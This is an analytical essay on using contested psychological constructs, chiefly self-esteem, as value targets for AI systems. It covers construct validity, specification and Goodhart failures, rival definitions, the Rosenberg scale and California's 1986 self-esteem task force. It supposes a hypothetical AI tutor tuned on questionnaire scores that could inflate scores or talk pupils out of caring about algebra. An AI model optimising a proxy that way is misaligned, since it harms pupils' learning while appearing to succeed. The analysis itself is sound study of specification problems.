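# Grounding AI Value Targets in Contested Psychological Constructs: The Case of Self-Esteem

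## Psychological constructs and the values given to AI systems

Designers of AI systems have to decide what those systems should promote, and some of the candidates come from psychology, such as well-being, flourishing and self-esteem. Psychologists study these qualities with questionnaires and experiments, and they have theories about their effects, for instance that they protect health or improve schooling. A designer who makes one of these qualities a goal for an AI system also relies on some of that research, which can turn out to be wrong.

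Suppose a developer tells an AI homework tutor to raise pupils' self-esteem, roughly their overall evaluation of their own worth, because the developer believes that pupils who think well of themselves do better at school. The tutor therefore praises pupils, corrects them gently and gives them an easier problem after a run of mistakes. Once a month the pupils answer a short questionnaire about how they see themselves, and the developer adjusts the tutor to raise their total scores.

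The tutor is invented, but real proposals resemble it. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets England's product safety standards for AI in education, has sections on emotional and social development and on mental health. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that human flourishing should become a technical target for AI. Their model is positive psychology, the branch of psychology that studies what makes lives go well.

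### Targets and specifications

An AI system's value target is the quality or state of affairs that people train or instruct it to promote. For the tutor, that is higher self-esteem. The developer chose this target to improve schoolwork, but better schoolwork is not part of the target unless the developer includes it. Otherwise, whether students' algebra improves has no effect on how the tutor is adjusted.

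The value specification is the text, reward, score or formula that conveys the target to the system. The tutor has two specifications, a sentence in its instructions and the questionnaire total. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is fairly easy when the system has to identify pictures containing a traffic light, but much harder when the designers cannot put their intentions into precise language, as with self-esteem.

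In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel lists several things an AI system could follow: a person's literal instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their interests or well-being. An AI tutor that followed revealed preferences might do pupils' homework for them. One that served their interests would need some account of what is good for them, and Gabriel looks to philosophy, psychology and economics for one. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, and includes a sense of self-worth among its widely accepted components. But people can agree that self-worth matters and still disagree about what it consists of, how to measure it and what effects it has.

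### Constructs, scales and validity

Self-esteem is what psychologists call a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that researchers assume is reflected in test performance. Psychologists can't measure self-esteem directly, so they infer it, usually from a scale, which is a set of questions with a rule for turning the answers into a number.

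Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that people who build computational systems often treat a construct and the number used to measure it as the same thing, and that this makes mismatches between them hard to anticipate. The tutor's developer does this by labelling the column of questionnaire totals "self-esteem".

Construct validity is the degree to which a scale measures the construct it is named after. Some tests can be checked against an outside standard. For example, results from a multiple-choice spelling test should agree with results from dictation. Self-esteem has no such standard. For constructs like this, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a scale against everything that theory implies about the construct. They imagine a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness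 to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make anxiety a more plausible explanation than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

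As a result, people with different theories of a construct cannot rely on the same validation of a test for it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a stricter standard. They wrote that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, the tutor's questionnaire could correlate with everything it should and still not be valid, because no single quality causes the answers.

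The demand that differences in an attribute cause differences in test scores is hard to apply because, as Larroulet Philippi (2020) points out in *Valid for What?*, it doesn't specify which differences have to cause which. If every difference in the attribute must show up in the scores, and nothing else may affect them, then no psychological test passes, since a test has a finite number of questions and a pupil's mood affects the answers. If only some differences in the attribute must cause some differences in the scores, the demand is too weak, because exam marks would count as a valid measure of self-esteem if self-esteem improved schoolwork even slightly. Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity depends on what the measurement is for. It also depends on the population. Researchers do not assume that a self-esteem scale validated in one country works in another, even after careful translation,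 so a developer who sells the tutor abroad would have to check the scale's validity again.

### Wording, scoring and reasons

A value specification can depend on psychology in its wording, its scoring and its rationale. The wording depends on psychology when it names a construct as the target, the scoring when designers use a psychological scale to judge whether the system has succeeded, and the rationale when they chose the construct because, according to a theory, it causes other goods. The tutor depends on psychology in all three ways, and any one of them can fail without the others failing.

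The wording of an instruction can give the tutor the wrong goal even when the theory and the scale behind it are sound. Suppose that psychologists use "self-esteem" to mean a quiet acceptance of oneself, that the questionnaire measures this acceptance well, and that the acceptance helps pupils learn. The language model inside the tutor may still take the word to mean pride in being better than others, and congratulate pupils on beating their classmates. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem with fairness, where people who seem to disagree about formulas often have different ideas of what fairness is. They advise stating which idea a measure expresses.

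The problem is worse if the word does not refer to any single quality. In *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2019), Stone distinguishes the validity of a measure from what she calls the legitimacy of the construct. If the construct is not legitimate, better wording won't help, and the scale cannot be valid either, at least by Borsboom and colleagues' standard, because it has nothing to measure.

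The scoring can fail even if the word is clear and the theory is true. After some months of praise, pupils may learn which boxes a confident child ticks, and tick them, without thinking any better of themselves. Cronbach and Meehl write that if coaching raises test scores without changing schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Adjusting the tutor based on the total scores makes this failure more likely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

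Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare in which the target was clear and nobody had refuted the theory, but the measure was wrong. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in special programmes, on the reasonable theory that those patients would benefit most. The models used to select them took the cost of care as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different care costs, partly because they had different access to care.

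AI developers cannot assume that their own tests are better defined or validated. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly fewer than half had no reported justification or evidence of construct validity.

The rationale can also fail, and this failure is the hardest for people working on the project to notice. In this case, the tutor understands "self-esteem" as its developer does, the questionnaire is accurate, and the pupils think better of themselves, but their marks don't change. Perhaps good marks raise self-esteem and not the other way round, or perhaps a calm home raises both. Rereading the instruction and rechecking the questionnaire would reveal no fault, because the tutor has done what the developer specified. Whether the developer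 has wasted a year depends on whether self-esteem is valuable only for what it brings about (instrumental value) or also in itself (intrinsic value).

The developer sees only a result, such as totals that went up and marks that did not, and has to work out what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is incorrect, or the study did not test the theory properly. Each requires a different fix. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, points out that where the theoretical framework is weak, a measure's failure to fit may count against the theory rather than the measure. A developer with a favourite theory will be tempted to blame the questionnaire instead.

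### The statistics behind the claims

Studies of whether self-esteem improves school performance report their results in a few standard statistics. The pupils and marks below are made up to show how each statistic works.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for statistically. In Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical example, a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring .40 gives .16, so arithmetic knowledge accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in test scores. If self-esteem and marks correlate at r = .10, self-esteem accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in marks. Of two pupils picked at random, the one with higher self-esteem will have the higher marks about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That hardly helps predict one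 pupil's marks, though a cheap improvement of that size might be worth having across a million pupils. The correlation alone does not show whether either causes the other.

A standardized regression coefficient, often written β, takes other factors into account. It gives the predicted difference in an outcome for a difference of one standard deviation in a predictor, with the other predictors held equal; a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that self-esteem in September correlates .25 with marks in September and .25 with marks the following June, and that September marks correlate .70 with June marks. The coefficient for self-esteem is then

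(.25 − .70 × .25) / (1 − .25²) = .075 / .9375 = .08.

If two pupils have the same September marks but one's self-esteem is a standard deviation higher, that pupil's June marks should be .08 standard deviations higher, or 1.2 points if marks have a standard deviation of 15 points. Psychologists call this a prospective effect, but it may not be causal, because an unmeasured factor could influence both self-esteem and the June marks.

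Researchers compare two groups using Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If pupils with the tutor average 62 points and pupils without it average 59, and the standard deviation is again 15, then d = 3 / 15 = 0.20. This is a small effect by the usual convention, and with groups of equal size it corresponds to a correlation of about .10. If pupils were randomly assigned to the tutor, the comparison is also much better evidence of cause than a correlation is, but it tests the effect of the whole tutor, including its praise and easier problems, rather than the effect of self-esteem alone.

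A meta-analysis pools many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually the larger ones. If one study of 900 pupils finds r = .05 and another of 100 pupils finds r = .30, the plain average is .175, but the average weighted by number of pupils is (900 × .05 + 100 × .30) / 1,000, or .075. Pooling reduces the influence of chance but does not correct a flaw that all the studies share. If researchers leave their null results unpublished, the pooled figure comes out too high.

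Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result appears again. A single failure may mean little, especially if the study is small. If the true correlation is .10, a repeat with 100 pupils will reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only about one time in six, and it takes nearly 800 pupils to reach it four times in five. Schimmack warns in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures. If the tutor's questionnaire really measures the wish to please adults, repeating the study won't teach the developer about self-esteem, even if the result replicates every time.

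Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, applied this worry to AI. They expected future systems to draw on psychology and neuroscience to understand human values, and they noted that results in several areas of science had replicated poorly. So they proposed an effort to replicate "linchpin" findings, the ones on which many other conclusions depend. For the tutor, the linchpin is the claim that higher self-esteem improves schooling. Sarma and colleagues wanted researchers to check such claims before anyone builds on them, but the tutor's developer has already written the instruction, and pupils are using the tutor. When designers tell an AI system to promote a psychological quality because a theory says it is good for people, and the theory then turns out to be weak or wrong, what should they do with the target?

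## What self-esteem is and how it is measured

Psychologists agree that self-esteem concerns how people value themselves, but they disagree about whether it is a feeling, a judgement, an achievement or a kind of warning signal. Whether raising self-esteem would do any good depends on which definition is used.

### Rival definitions

The modern concept goes back to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which defines self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, meaning the things a person sets out to be or do. James had staked everything on being a psychologist, so he felt mortified when others knew more psychology than he did, but his ignorance of Greek didn't bother him because he had never set out to be a linguist. Similarly, the second-best boxer in the world may be ashamed of losing to one man, while a weakling whom anyone could beat feels no shame because he gave up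 fighting long ago.

James defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, so it rises when a person succeeds more or aims lower. For example, a pupil who aims for 80 marks and gets 60 has a ratio of .75, and can raise it to 1 by scoring 80 or by deciding that 60 is enough. James thought that giving up a pretension was as great a relief as satisfying it. An AI tutor could therefore raise self-esteem, in James's sense, by persuading pupils that algebra doesn't matter, which would make them feel better but learn less. Vroom (2015) notes in *The Changing Faces of Self-Esteem*, a thesis on the history of the concept, that James regarded self-esteem as a by-product of success, not its cause.

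James also noticed that people have an average tone of self-feeling that is independent of their objective reasons for satisfaction, which the fraction doesn't explain. A man in wretched circumstances may be conceited, and a successful one may doubt himself all his life.

That general tone is closer to what the sociologist Morris Rosenberg set out to measure in 1965. *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, UBC Sauder's reference page on his questionnaire, quotes his definition of self-esteem as "a positive or negative attitude toward" the self, and adds that he meant feeling good enough, not feeling superior. Most researchers now use a similar definition. *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?* (Orth and Robins, 2022) defines self-esteem as a person's subjective evaluation of their worth as a person. Rosenberg believed that this attitude largely determines how people think, feel and behave, but the definition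 doesn't imply this. If self-esteem is defined this way, only studies of outcomes can show whether raising it helps, and the two largest reviews of those studies disagree.

Nathaniel Branden, a psychotherapist whose popular books did much to launch the self-esteem movement, had a more demanding idea of self-esteem. Vroom traces it to the novelist Ayn Rand, Branden's mentor, and finds that Branden's first book on the subject barely refers to other psychologists. Branden's *Our Urgent Need for Self-Esteem* defines self-esteem as the experience of being competent to cope with life's basic challenges and worthy of happiness. It rests on six practices: living consciously, accepting oneself, taking responsibility, asserting oneself, living purposefully and acting with integrity, which includes keeping promises. Branden's *What Self Esteem Is and Is Not* adds that people have to earn self-esteem,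 and that neither praise nor letting pupils believe they know more than they do can produce it. Branden calls a show of confidence without these practices behind it pseudo-self-esteem.

If Branden is right, the tutor's praise is useless, and the developer should be teaching pupils to face facts and finish what they start. Raising self-esteem would then almost certainly help, but partly because his definition of self-esteem already includes acting responsibly. The benefits might come entirely from the six practices and not from the inner experience. At least one proposal for specifying an AI system's values uses Branden's conception, so the difference between his definition and the one behind most of the research matters in practice.

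In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, the psychologist Mark Leary (1999) asks instead what self-esteem is for. He proposes sociometer theory, which holds that self-esteem is the output of a mechanism that detects signs of rejection. Humans may have evolved this mechanism because early humans who lost their place in a group were unlikely to survive. State self-esteem changes from moment to moment with how much people think others value them. Trait self-esteem is the baseline, a general sense of being the sort of person whom others accept. The theory explains why an event affects self-esteem much more when other people know, or might find out, about it, a pattern that is awkward for the view that self-esteem is a private judgement. Terror management theory holds instead that self-esteem protects people from the fear of death, but Leary finds the evidence for that specific function lacking.

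If self-esteem is a gauge, raising it directly does not change what it measures. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Leary compares raising self-esteem to altering the figures on a bank statement, which won't pay any bills. On this account, low self-esteem is associated with depression, loneliness and school failure because rejection contributes to all of them. Leary argues that some programmes that raise self-esteem seem to help because they usually also teach social skills, self-control or problem solving, which make people more acceptable to others or at least make them feel so.

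The bank statement comparison leaves out part of Leary's own theory, in which a low reading draws a person's attention to a threatened relationship and motivates them to repair it. Tampering with the reading could therefore do harm, since a pupil whom the tutor has cheered up may not notice that classmates are losing patience. But Orth and Robins cite long-term studies in which self-esteem predicts later changes in the quality of relationships, and vice versa. If both effects are causal, raising the reading could improve those relationships, perhaps because pupils who expect to be liked are readier to make friends. Leary wrote in 1999 that no direct evidence showed self-esteem causing anything, and whether that is still true is a large part of the present dispute.

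Jennifer Crocker and her colleagues returned to James's point that people stake their worth on some things and not others. Crocker and Park (2003) define a contingency of self-worth as a domain in which people have staked their self-esteem, so that their view of their own worth depends on how they do in it. Park, Crocker and Mickelson (2004) list seven such domains among college students: others' approval, appearance, family support, academic competence, virtue, competition and God's love. Crocker and Park (2011) set out the model's testable predictions. Success and failure should affect self-esteem more in domains where people have staked their worth, and people should work harder in those domains. They should also try to avoid drops in self-esteem, for example by not attempting anything difficult.

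Crocker therefore considers a pupil's total self-esteem score less informative than what the pupil's self-esteem depends on. Praise for good marks will temporarily raise the self-esteem of a pupil who bases it on schoolwork, and may teach other pupils to do the same, which might make them study harder. But Ohio State University's page for the questionnaire that measures these domains, *Contingencies of Self-Worth (CSW) Scale*, says that contingent self-worth probably goes with feelings of pressure and stress, and Crocker argues that pursuing self-esteem has serious drawbacks even when it succeeds. The alternative would be self-worth that depends on nothing in particular, but in *Contingencies of Self-Worth* (2001), Crocker and Connie Wolfe left open whether anyone has that.

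### The Rosenberg scale

Nearly all the evidence about self-esteem comes from questionnaires, most often Rosenberg's, which has ten statements. Five are favourable: that one is a person of worth, has good qualities, can do things as well as most people, takes a positive attitude toward oneself and is satisfied with oneself. The other five are unfavourable: that one is a failure, has little to be proud of, wishes for more self-respect, feels useless at times and at times feels no good at all.

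People rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Rosenberg's old department at the University of Maryland publishes a scoring key that gives 3 points for strongly agreeing with a favourable statement and 0 for strongly disagreeing. Unfavourable statements are scored in reverse, and totals run from 0 to 30. Some researchers number the answers from 1 to 4 instead, which gives totals from 10 to 40, so a score of 25 is hard to interpret without knowing which numbering was used.

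Rosenberg developed his self-esteem scale with 5,024 pupils in the last two years of high school, at ten randomly chosen schools in New York State. The scale gives consistent results. When people take it twice, their scores typically correlate at .82 to .88. It is less certain whether the scale measures one thing. Some studies find a single factor behind the answers, and others find two, self-confidence and self-deprecation. If there are two, pupils can get the same total for different reasons, one because he claims few merits and another because he admits to many faults.

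Vroom points out that the scale measures less than Rosenberg meant by self-esteem. Rosenberg wrote that people with high self-esteem want to grow and overcome their deficiencies, but none of the ten statements covers this. A pupil could score 30 points while seeing no need to improve at anything.

Average scores on self-esteem scales are typically far above the midpoint, often by more than a standard deviation, according to *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* (Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues, 2003). Scoring above the midpoint doesn't require especially high self-regard. On Rosenberg's scale, where the midpoint is 15, someone who agrees with all five favourable statements and disagrees with all five unfavourable ones scores 20, without strongly agreeing or disagreeing with any of them.

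These averages count against the idea, common in the self-esteem movement, that American society suffers from an epidemic of low self-esteem. Baumeister and colleagues found no evidence of one. But the midpoint has no special meaning. Nobody has shown that a person needs 15 points, or 20, to be all right, and some people score high because they are trying to make a good impression. So although the questionnaires don't reveal an epidemic, the averages don't show that everyone thinks well enough of themselves.

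Researchers often divide a sample at the median and call the bottom half "low in self-esteem". Because average scores are high, many people in that half score above the midpoint of the scale. They like themselves reasonably well, though less than people in the top half do.

### Global and domain-specific self-esteem

Rosenberg's scale measures a person's overall evaluation of themselves, which psychologists call global self-esteem. Domain-specific self-esteem is a person's evaluation of themselves in one area, such as schoolwork, friendships or looks. The two can differ, as when a boy thinks he is hopeless at mathematics but a perfectly good person.

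Baumeister and colleagues see no reason to expect a general sense of worth to predict a trigonometry quiz mark, since many people don't care about trigonometry. Prediction improves when the questions are about the subject being tested and the person thinks that subject is important. But very narrow questions may predict performance only because people know how good they are at the task. If so, changing pupils' opinions of their long division wouldn't change how well they do it.

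Questions about academic self-esteem would fit the tutor developer's goal better. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that people who run well-meaning programmes prefer global self-esteem because it involves more emotion.

### Narcissism and other neighbours

Narcissism also involves a favourable view of oneself, but with a sense of superiority and entitlement. Orth and Robins put its correlation with self-esteem at about .30 to .40, so each accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in the other. That is much too low for two measures of the same thing. Baumeister and colleagues report that very few narcissists have low self-esteem, but many people with high self-esteem are not narcissists.

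The Rosenberg scale alone doesn't distinguish self-esteem from narcissism, because a narcissist will also agree that they can do things as well as most people. To separate the two, researchers have to give a narcissism questionnaire as well and compare people who have the same narcissism score but different self-esteem scores. Self-esteem and narcissism then sometimes have opposite associations, for instance with antisocial behaviour. A developer who tracks only self-esteem totals would not know whether the tutor was making pupils contented or entitled.

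Low self-esteem is hard to separate from depression and from neuroticism, a general tendency to negative emotion. Self-esteem and depression correlate at -.4 to -.6, and low self-esteem is one of the symptoms of depression. Baumeister and colleagues also cite work by Judge, Erez and Bono, who found that self-esteem, neuroticism, a sense of control over events and a sense of being effective overlapped so heavily that they seemed to reflect one broader quality. If that is correct, studies of self-esteem are partly studies of neuroticism, and a theory that credits self-esteem in particular may have picked out the wrong quality.

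### Implicit measures

Questionnaires only record what people are willing to report, so some psychologists have looked for a measure that people cannot fake. In the best-known test, people sort words by pressing keys, and the experimenter checks whether they are faster when words about themselves share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. Another test measures how much people prefer the letters in their own name. Both tests are meant to measure implicit self-esteem, an automatic evaluation of oneself that a person may not be aware of.

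In 2003 Baumeister and colleagues called research on implicit self-esteem promising but too new to rely on. By 2022 Orth and Robins had set it aside, saying that implicit measures have limited validity. Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker had already found some of the problems when they compared seven such measures in *Stalking the Perfect Measure of Implicit Self-Esteem?* (2000). The measures did not correlate with one another, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same quality. Only some gave similar results when people took them again, and as a group they were poor at predicting what self-esteem ought to predict. They also correlated weakly with questionnaires, but this is less damaging because it would be expected if unconscious self-esteem is separate from the conscious kind. Implicit measures therefore do not provide the outside standard that self-esteem questionnaires lack.

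### Accurate and inflated scores

Suppose two people both score 28 on a self-esteem scale. One is secure, knows her strengths and takes criticism calmly. The other is conceited and turns nasty when anyone doubts him. Baumeister and colleagues count both as having high self-esteem, because their definition doesn't require a person's self-view to be accurate. Branden thought the same choice absurd when Baumeister made it in an earlier paper, and wrote that a definition that covers both the pioneering scientist and the murderous megalomaniac leaves the term without any usable meaning.

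There is evidence that people with the same high self-esteem score can differ in important ways. Michael Kernis and his colleagues measured both the level of people's self-esteem and how much it fluctuated. People with high but unstable self-esteem were more hostile than people with low self-esteem, while people with high, stable self-esteem were the least hostile. Averaging all high scorers together would hide this difference. Inflated self-views are also common. In a study by Gabriel, Critelli and Ee, self-esteem correlated .35 with self-rated intelligence but had no statistically significant correlation (−.07) with intelligence test scores.

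Branden has a point, but his definition makes self-esteem harder to measure. If self-esteem includes accuracy and good conduct, a questionnaire about how people feel is not enough, because someone has to check the facts about each person. Baumeister and colleagues keep a concept that is easy to measure and accept that it lumps different people together.

A man might also score 8 because he has let down everyone who relied on him. His low opinion of his conduct would be accurate. Leary would say that the gauge is working, and his essay for SPSP recommends that people in this position become better friends and colleagues, which will probably raise their self-esteem anyway. Branden would also start with the man's conduct. James would add that the man could feel better by ceasing to care, though this wouldn't help the people he let down.

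The scale does not separate factual claims from moral ones. The statement about doing things as well as most people is partly factual, and for some people it is false. The statement about being a person of worth, on a level with others, looks more like a moral claim, and many people would say it is true of everybody. The man may be right about his conduct but mistaken in thinking himself worthless. A designer could want an AI system to correct his belief about his worth and leave his belief about his conduct alone, but making either belief more positive would raise his total score.

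### Japan and the question of universality

Many psychologists have assumed that the pursuit of self-esteem is a universal human need, and some have argued that it evolved (Crocker and Park, 2004). Heine, Lehman, Markus and Kitayama disputed this in *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* (1999). They reviewed research on Japan and found little sign that people there needed to think well of themselves. Self-criticism seemed more typical, and they concluded that the need, as psychologists had described it, was rooted in North American culture.

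Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi replied in *Pancultural Self-Enhancement* (2003) that researchers had been looking for self-enhancement in the wrong qualities. In their study, Americans rated themselves favourably on individualistic qualities such as independence, while Japanese participants did so on collectivistic ones such as loyalty. Both groups rated themselves favourably on the qualities they considered important, which fits James's view that self-esteem depends on success in what a person values.

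Heine and Hamamura were not persuaded that self-enhancement is universal. Their 2007 meta-analysis, *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement*, found a large self-serving bias among Westerners (d = .87) and none among East Asians (d = −.01). East Asians did rate themselves above average when asked to compare themselves with the average person, the kind of comparison Sedikides and colleagues had used. Heine and Hamamura consider that method flawed because people tend to rate almost any individual above the average for that person's group. Implicit self-esteem was the only kind of measure on which the cultures did not differ. Defenders of universality can cite this result, but it comes from the tests with the weakest validity.

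I think Heine and his colleagues have the stronger argument about open self-praise, but whether a deeper universal motive exists remains unsettled. In a study published in 2005, Schmitt and Allik gave Rosenberg's scale to nearly 17,000 people in 53 nations. Every national average was above the midpoint, though Japan's, the lowest, was only just above it. People in different countries also interpreted the unfavourable statements differently, so Schmitt and Allik cautioned against comparing national scores directly. The gap between a Japanese pupil's score of 16 and an American pupil's 22 may reflect differences in self-regard, manners or interpretation of the questions. An AI tutor adjusted to raise the Japanese pupil's score to 22 would treat the whole gap as a lack of self-esteem.

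## The self-esteem movement and the California task force

In 1986 California made self-esteem a matter of state policy, although psychologists had not agreed on what it was and nobody had shown that raising it did any good. Within five years thousands of schools were running programmes to raise it. By then scholars working for the state had reported that the links between self-esteem and social problems were mostly weak or absent.

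### Vasconcellos and his bill

The policy began with John Vasconcellos, a Democrat in the California State Assembly. In his preface to *The Social Importance of Self-Esteem* (Mecca, Smelser and Vasconcellos, 1989), a collection of research reviews written for the state, he describes a strict Catholic upbringing that left him successful and miserable. He says he lost an election for eighth-grade president by one vote because he had not voted for himself. In 1966 he began therapy with a priest who used the methods of Carl Rogers, a psychologist who believed that people are naturally inclined to become constructive and trustworthy.

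From 1980 Vasconcellos headed the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, which reviewed the state budget. California was spending more than a billion dollars a year on building prisons and two billion on running them, but hardly anything on preventing crime. The radio documentary *You and Me and Mr. Self-Esteem* (Kielty and Radke, 2026) includes a recording in which he explains how he settled on self-esteem as the remedy. Within about five weeks he read that pupils who drop out lack self-esteem and that drug addicts probably do too, and heard a speaker say the same about pregnant teenagers.

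Vasconcellos's first bill died in the state senate in 1984. Governor George Deukmejian, a Republican, vetoed the second, saying that researchers had studied self-esteem enough and that any further work belonged in the university. For the third, Vasconcellos added "personal and social responsibility" to the title, which appealed to conservatives, and limited it to six problems: crime and violence, alcohol and drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, child abuse, chronic welfare dependency and failure at school. Deukmejian signed the bill in September 1986.

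The law created a task force of 25 members for three years, with a budget of $245,000 a year, or $735,000 in all, which was less than three cents per Californian. Thirteen members were Republicans and twelve were Democrats, and they included therapists, police officers and estate agents. In 1987 Garry Trudeau mocked the task force in his comic strip *Doonesbury*, which made it nationally famous.

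The legislature asked the task force to compile research on whether self-esteem was a cause of the six problems, find out how people gain and lose it, and identify good programmes. The law left the causal question open, but the body's full name was the California Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility, and there would be little reason to promote self-esteem if it were not a cause.

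### The argument for a social vaccine

Vasconcellos reasoned that people in trouble tend to have low self-esteem, so low self-esteem causes trouble, so raising self-esteem will prevent it. Neither conclusion follows from the claim before it.

The claim that troubled people have low self-esteem came largely from people who worked with them. A counsellor who works with dropouts doesn't meet the pupils who think badly of themselves and stay at school. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 pupils, 300 have low self-esteem and 100 drop out, including 40 of the 300. The counsellor finds low self-esteem in 40 per cent of the dropouts, so it looks like an important part of the problem. But the other 260 pupils with low self-esteem stay at school, where they make up 29 per cent of those who remain, and the correlation between low self-esteem and dropping out is only about .07.

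Even this small correlation might not mean that low self-esteem makes pupils drop out. Failing at school could lower their self-esteem, or trouble at home could cause both.

Suppose low self-esteem accounts for the whole difference between the two groups. A programme that brought the 300 pupils' dropout rate down to everyone else's would prevent about 14 of the 100 dropouts. Even that would require raising the self-esteem of all 300 and keeping it up. The added self-esteem would also need to have the same effect as other pupils' self-esteem, which may have come from doing well.

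Vasconcellos called self-esteem a possible "social vaccine". In *Self-Esteem Task Force Gets Down to Grass Roots*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times article, he describes the project as a search for a vaccine against six social ills. The comparison can hold even if low self-esteem doesn't cause those ills. A measles vaccine protects children even though a virus, not a lack of vaccine, causes measles, and self-esteem might similarly help people cope with hardships that have nothing to do with how they see themselves. Baumeister and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the movement, call this an astute speculation. But researchers test a vaccine by giving it to some people and not to others, and the legislature had asked the task force only to collect information.

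Vasconcellos also hoped, at one point, that self-esteem would help balance the state budget, because people with high self-esteem earn more and therefore pay more tax. This again infers a cause from a correlation, though a good salary may well raise a person's self-esteem.

### What the scholars found

The task force asked the University of California to review the research. Neil Smelser, a sociologist at Berkeley, wrote the introduction to Mecca and colleagues' volume. The introduction is strange because he reports that the evidence is poor but remains convinced of the theory.

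Smelser starts from the intuition that people who think well of themselves take charge of their lives, while people who feel worthless drink too much, leave their jobs or take their anger out on others. He says of the claim that low self-esteem causes social problems, "We all know this to be true", and adds that nobody needed a task force to be convinced of it. The remaining task was to determine whether it was "scientifically true". He also grants that self-esteem is an effect of how others treat people, as when teachers keep telling a child that he is stupid.

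He calls it disappointing that every chapter found such low associations between self-esteem and its supposed consequences. Self-esteem did correlate with classroom achievement, and teenage girls with high self-esteem were more likely to use contraceptives. But the association was usually mixed, insignificant or absent, including for teenage pregnancy, child abuse and most alcohol and drug abuse. Studies of chronic welfare dependency had almost never measured self-esteem.

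Smelser writes "We all know this to be true" seven pages before these results, while setting out the intuitive case, which he then calls only a partial diagnosis. Baumeister and colleagues quote the line as if it were his response to the results. Their criticism is still fair, because two pages after reporting the low associations he writes that "the link that we all know exists is shrouded in error".

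He offered several reasons why a real link might not show up. Researchers had often failed to measure self-esteem. Self-esteem might slightly influence many kinds of behaviour and so correlate weakly with each. The behaviour might also raise self-esteem and hide the effect of earlier low self-esteem, as when a lonely girl feels better about herself after becoming pregnant. Researchers had also neglected other factors, such as intelligence. But he thought the main reason was probably poor measurement.

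Poor measurement weakens correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a self-esteem questionnaire has a reliability of .85, a measure of drug use has a reliability of only .50, and the two correlate at .10. The corrected figure is .10 / √(.85 × .50), or about .15. So unreliable measures could hide a somewhat larger link, but not a strong one. If the questionnaires measured something other than self-esteem, this correction wouldn't help, but then the studies wouldn't support the theory either. Controlling for intelligence could well weaken the link between self-esteem and school marks, since bright pupils may have both higher self-esteem and better marks.

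Smelser's list leaves out the simplest explanation, that self-esteem has little effect. Cronbach and Meehl had said that a prediction may fail because the test, the study or the theory is flawed, and Smelser hardly considers that the theory might be wrong.

Smelser also reports findings that count against treating self-esteem as something to maximize. Psychoactive drugs seemed to raise it. Black children who had started school in integrated classrooms had lower self-esteem than those whose schools were still effectively segregated, and he remarks that few people would bring back segregation for that reason. One television campaign against child abuse tried to make abusive parents ashamed of their behaviour, which presumably meant lowering their self-esteem.

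His advice on policy was more careful than his theory. He wanted large studies that followed people for years, and he favoured spending on self-esteem only through cautious experiments and model programmes, with continuous evaluation.

### The 1990 report

The task force published its own conclusions, *Toward a State of Esteem*, in January 1990. In a passage quoted in the online magazine Matter (2014), the task force called self-esteem "the likeliest candidate for a social vaccine" and said that the lack of it was central to most of the state's personal and social ills. The scholars had found nothing to justify the claim about the state's ills.

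Members had argued until the end about what self-esteem was. The guide to the task force's papers, the California State Archives' *Task Force to Promote Self-Esteem and Personal and Social Responsibility Records*, describes a dispute between members who thought nobody could have self-esteem without taking responsibility for their actions and members who thought responsibility could come only after self-esteem. The report combined the two views by defining self-esteem as valuing oneself, answering for one's own conduct and treating others responsibly.

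Like Branden's, this definition makes it almost true by definition that people with self-esteem behave well. Smelser had warned against this, saying that the cause had to be defined separately from its effects. The report's definition also didn't match what researchers had measured, since the usual questionnaires don't cover responsibility.

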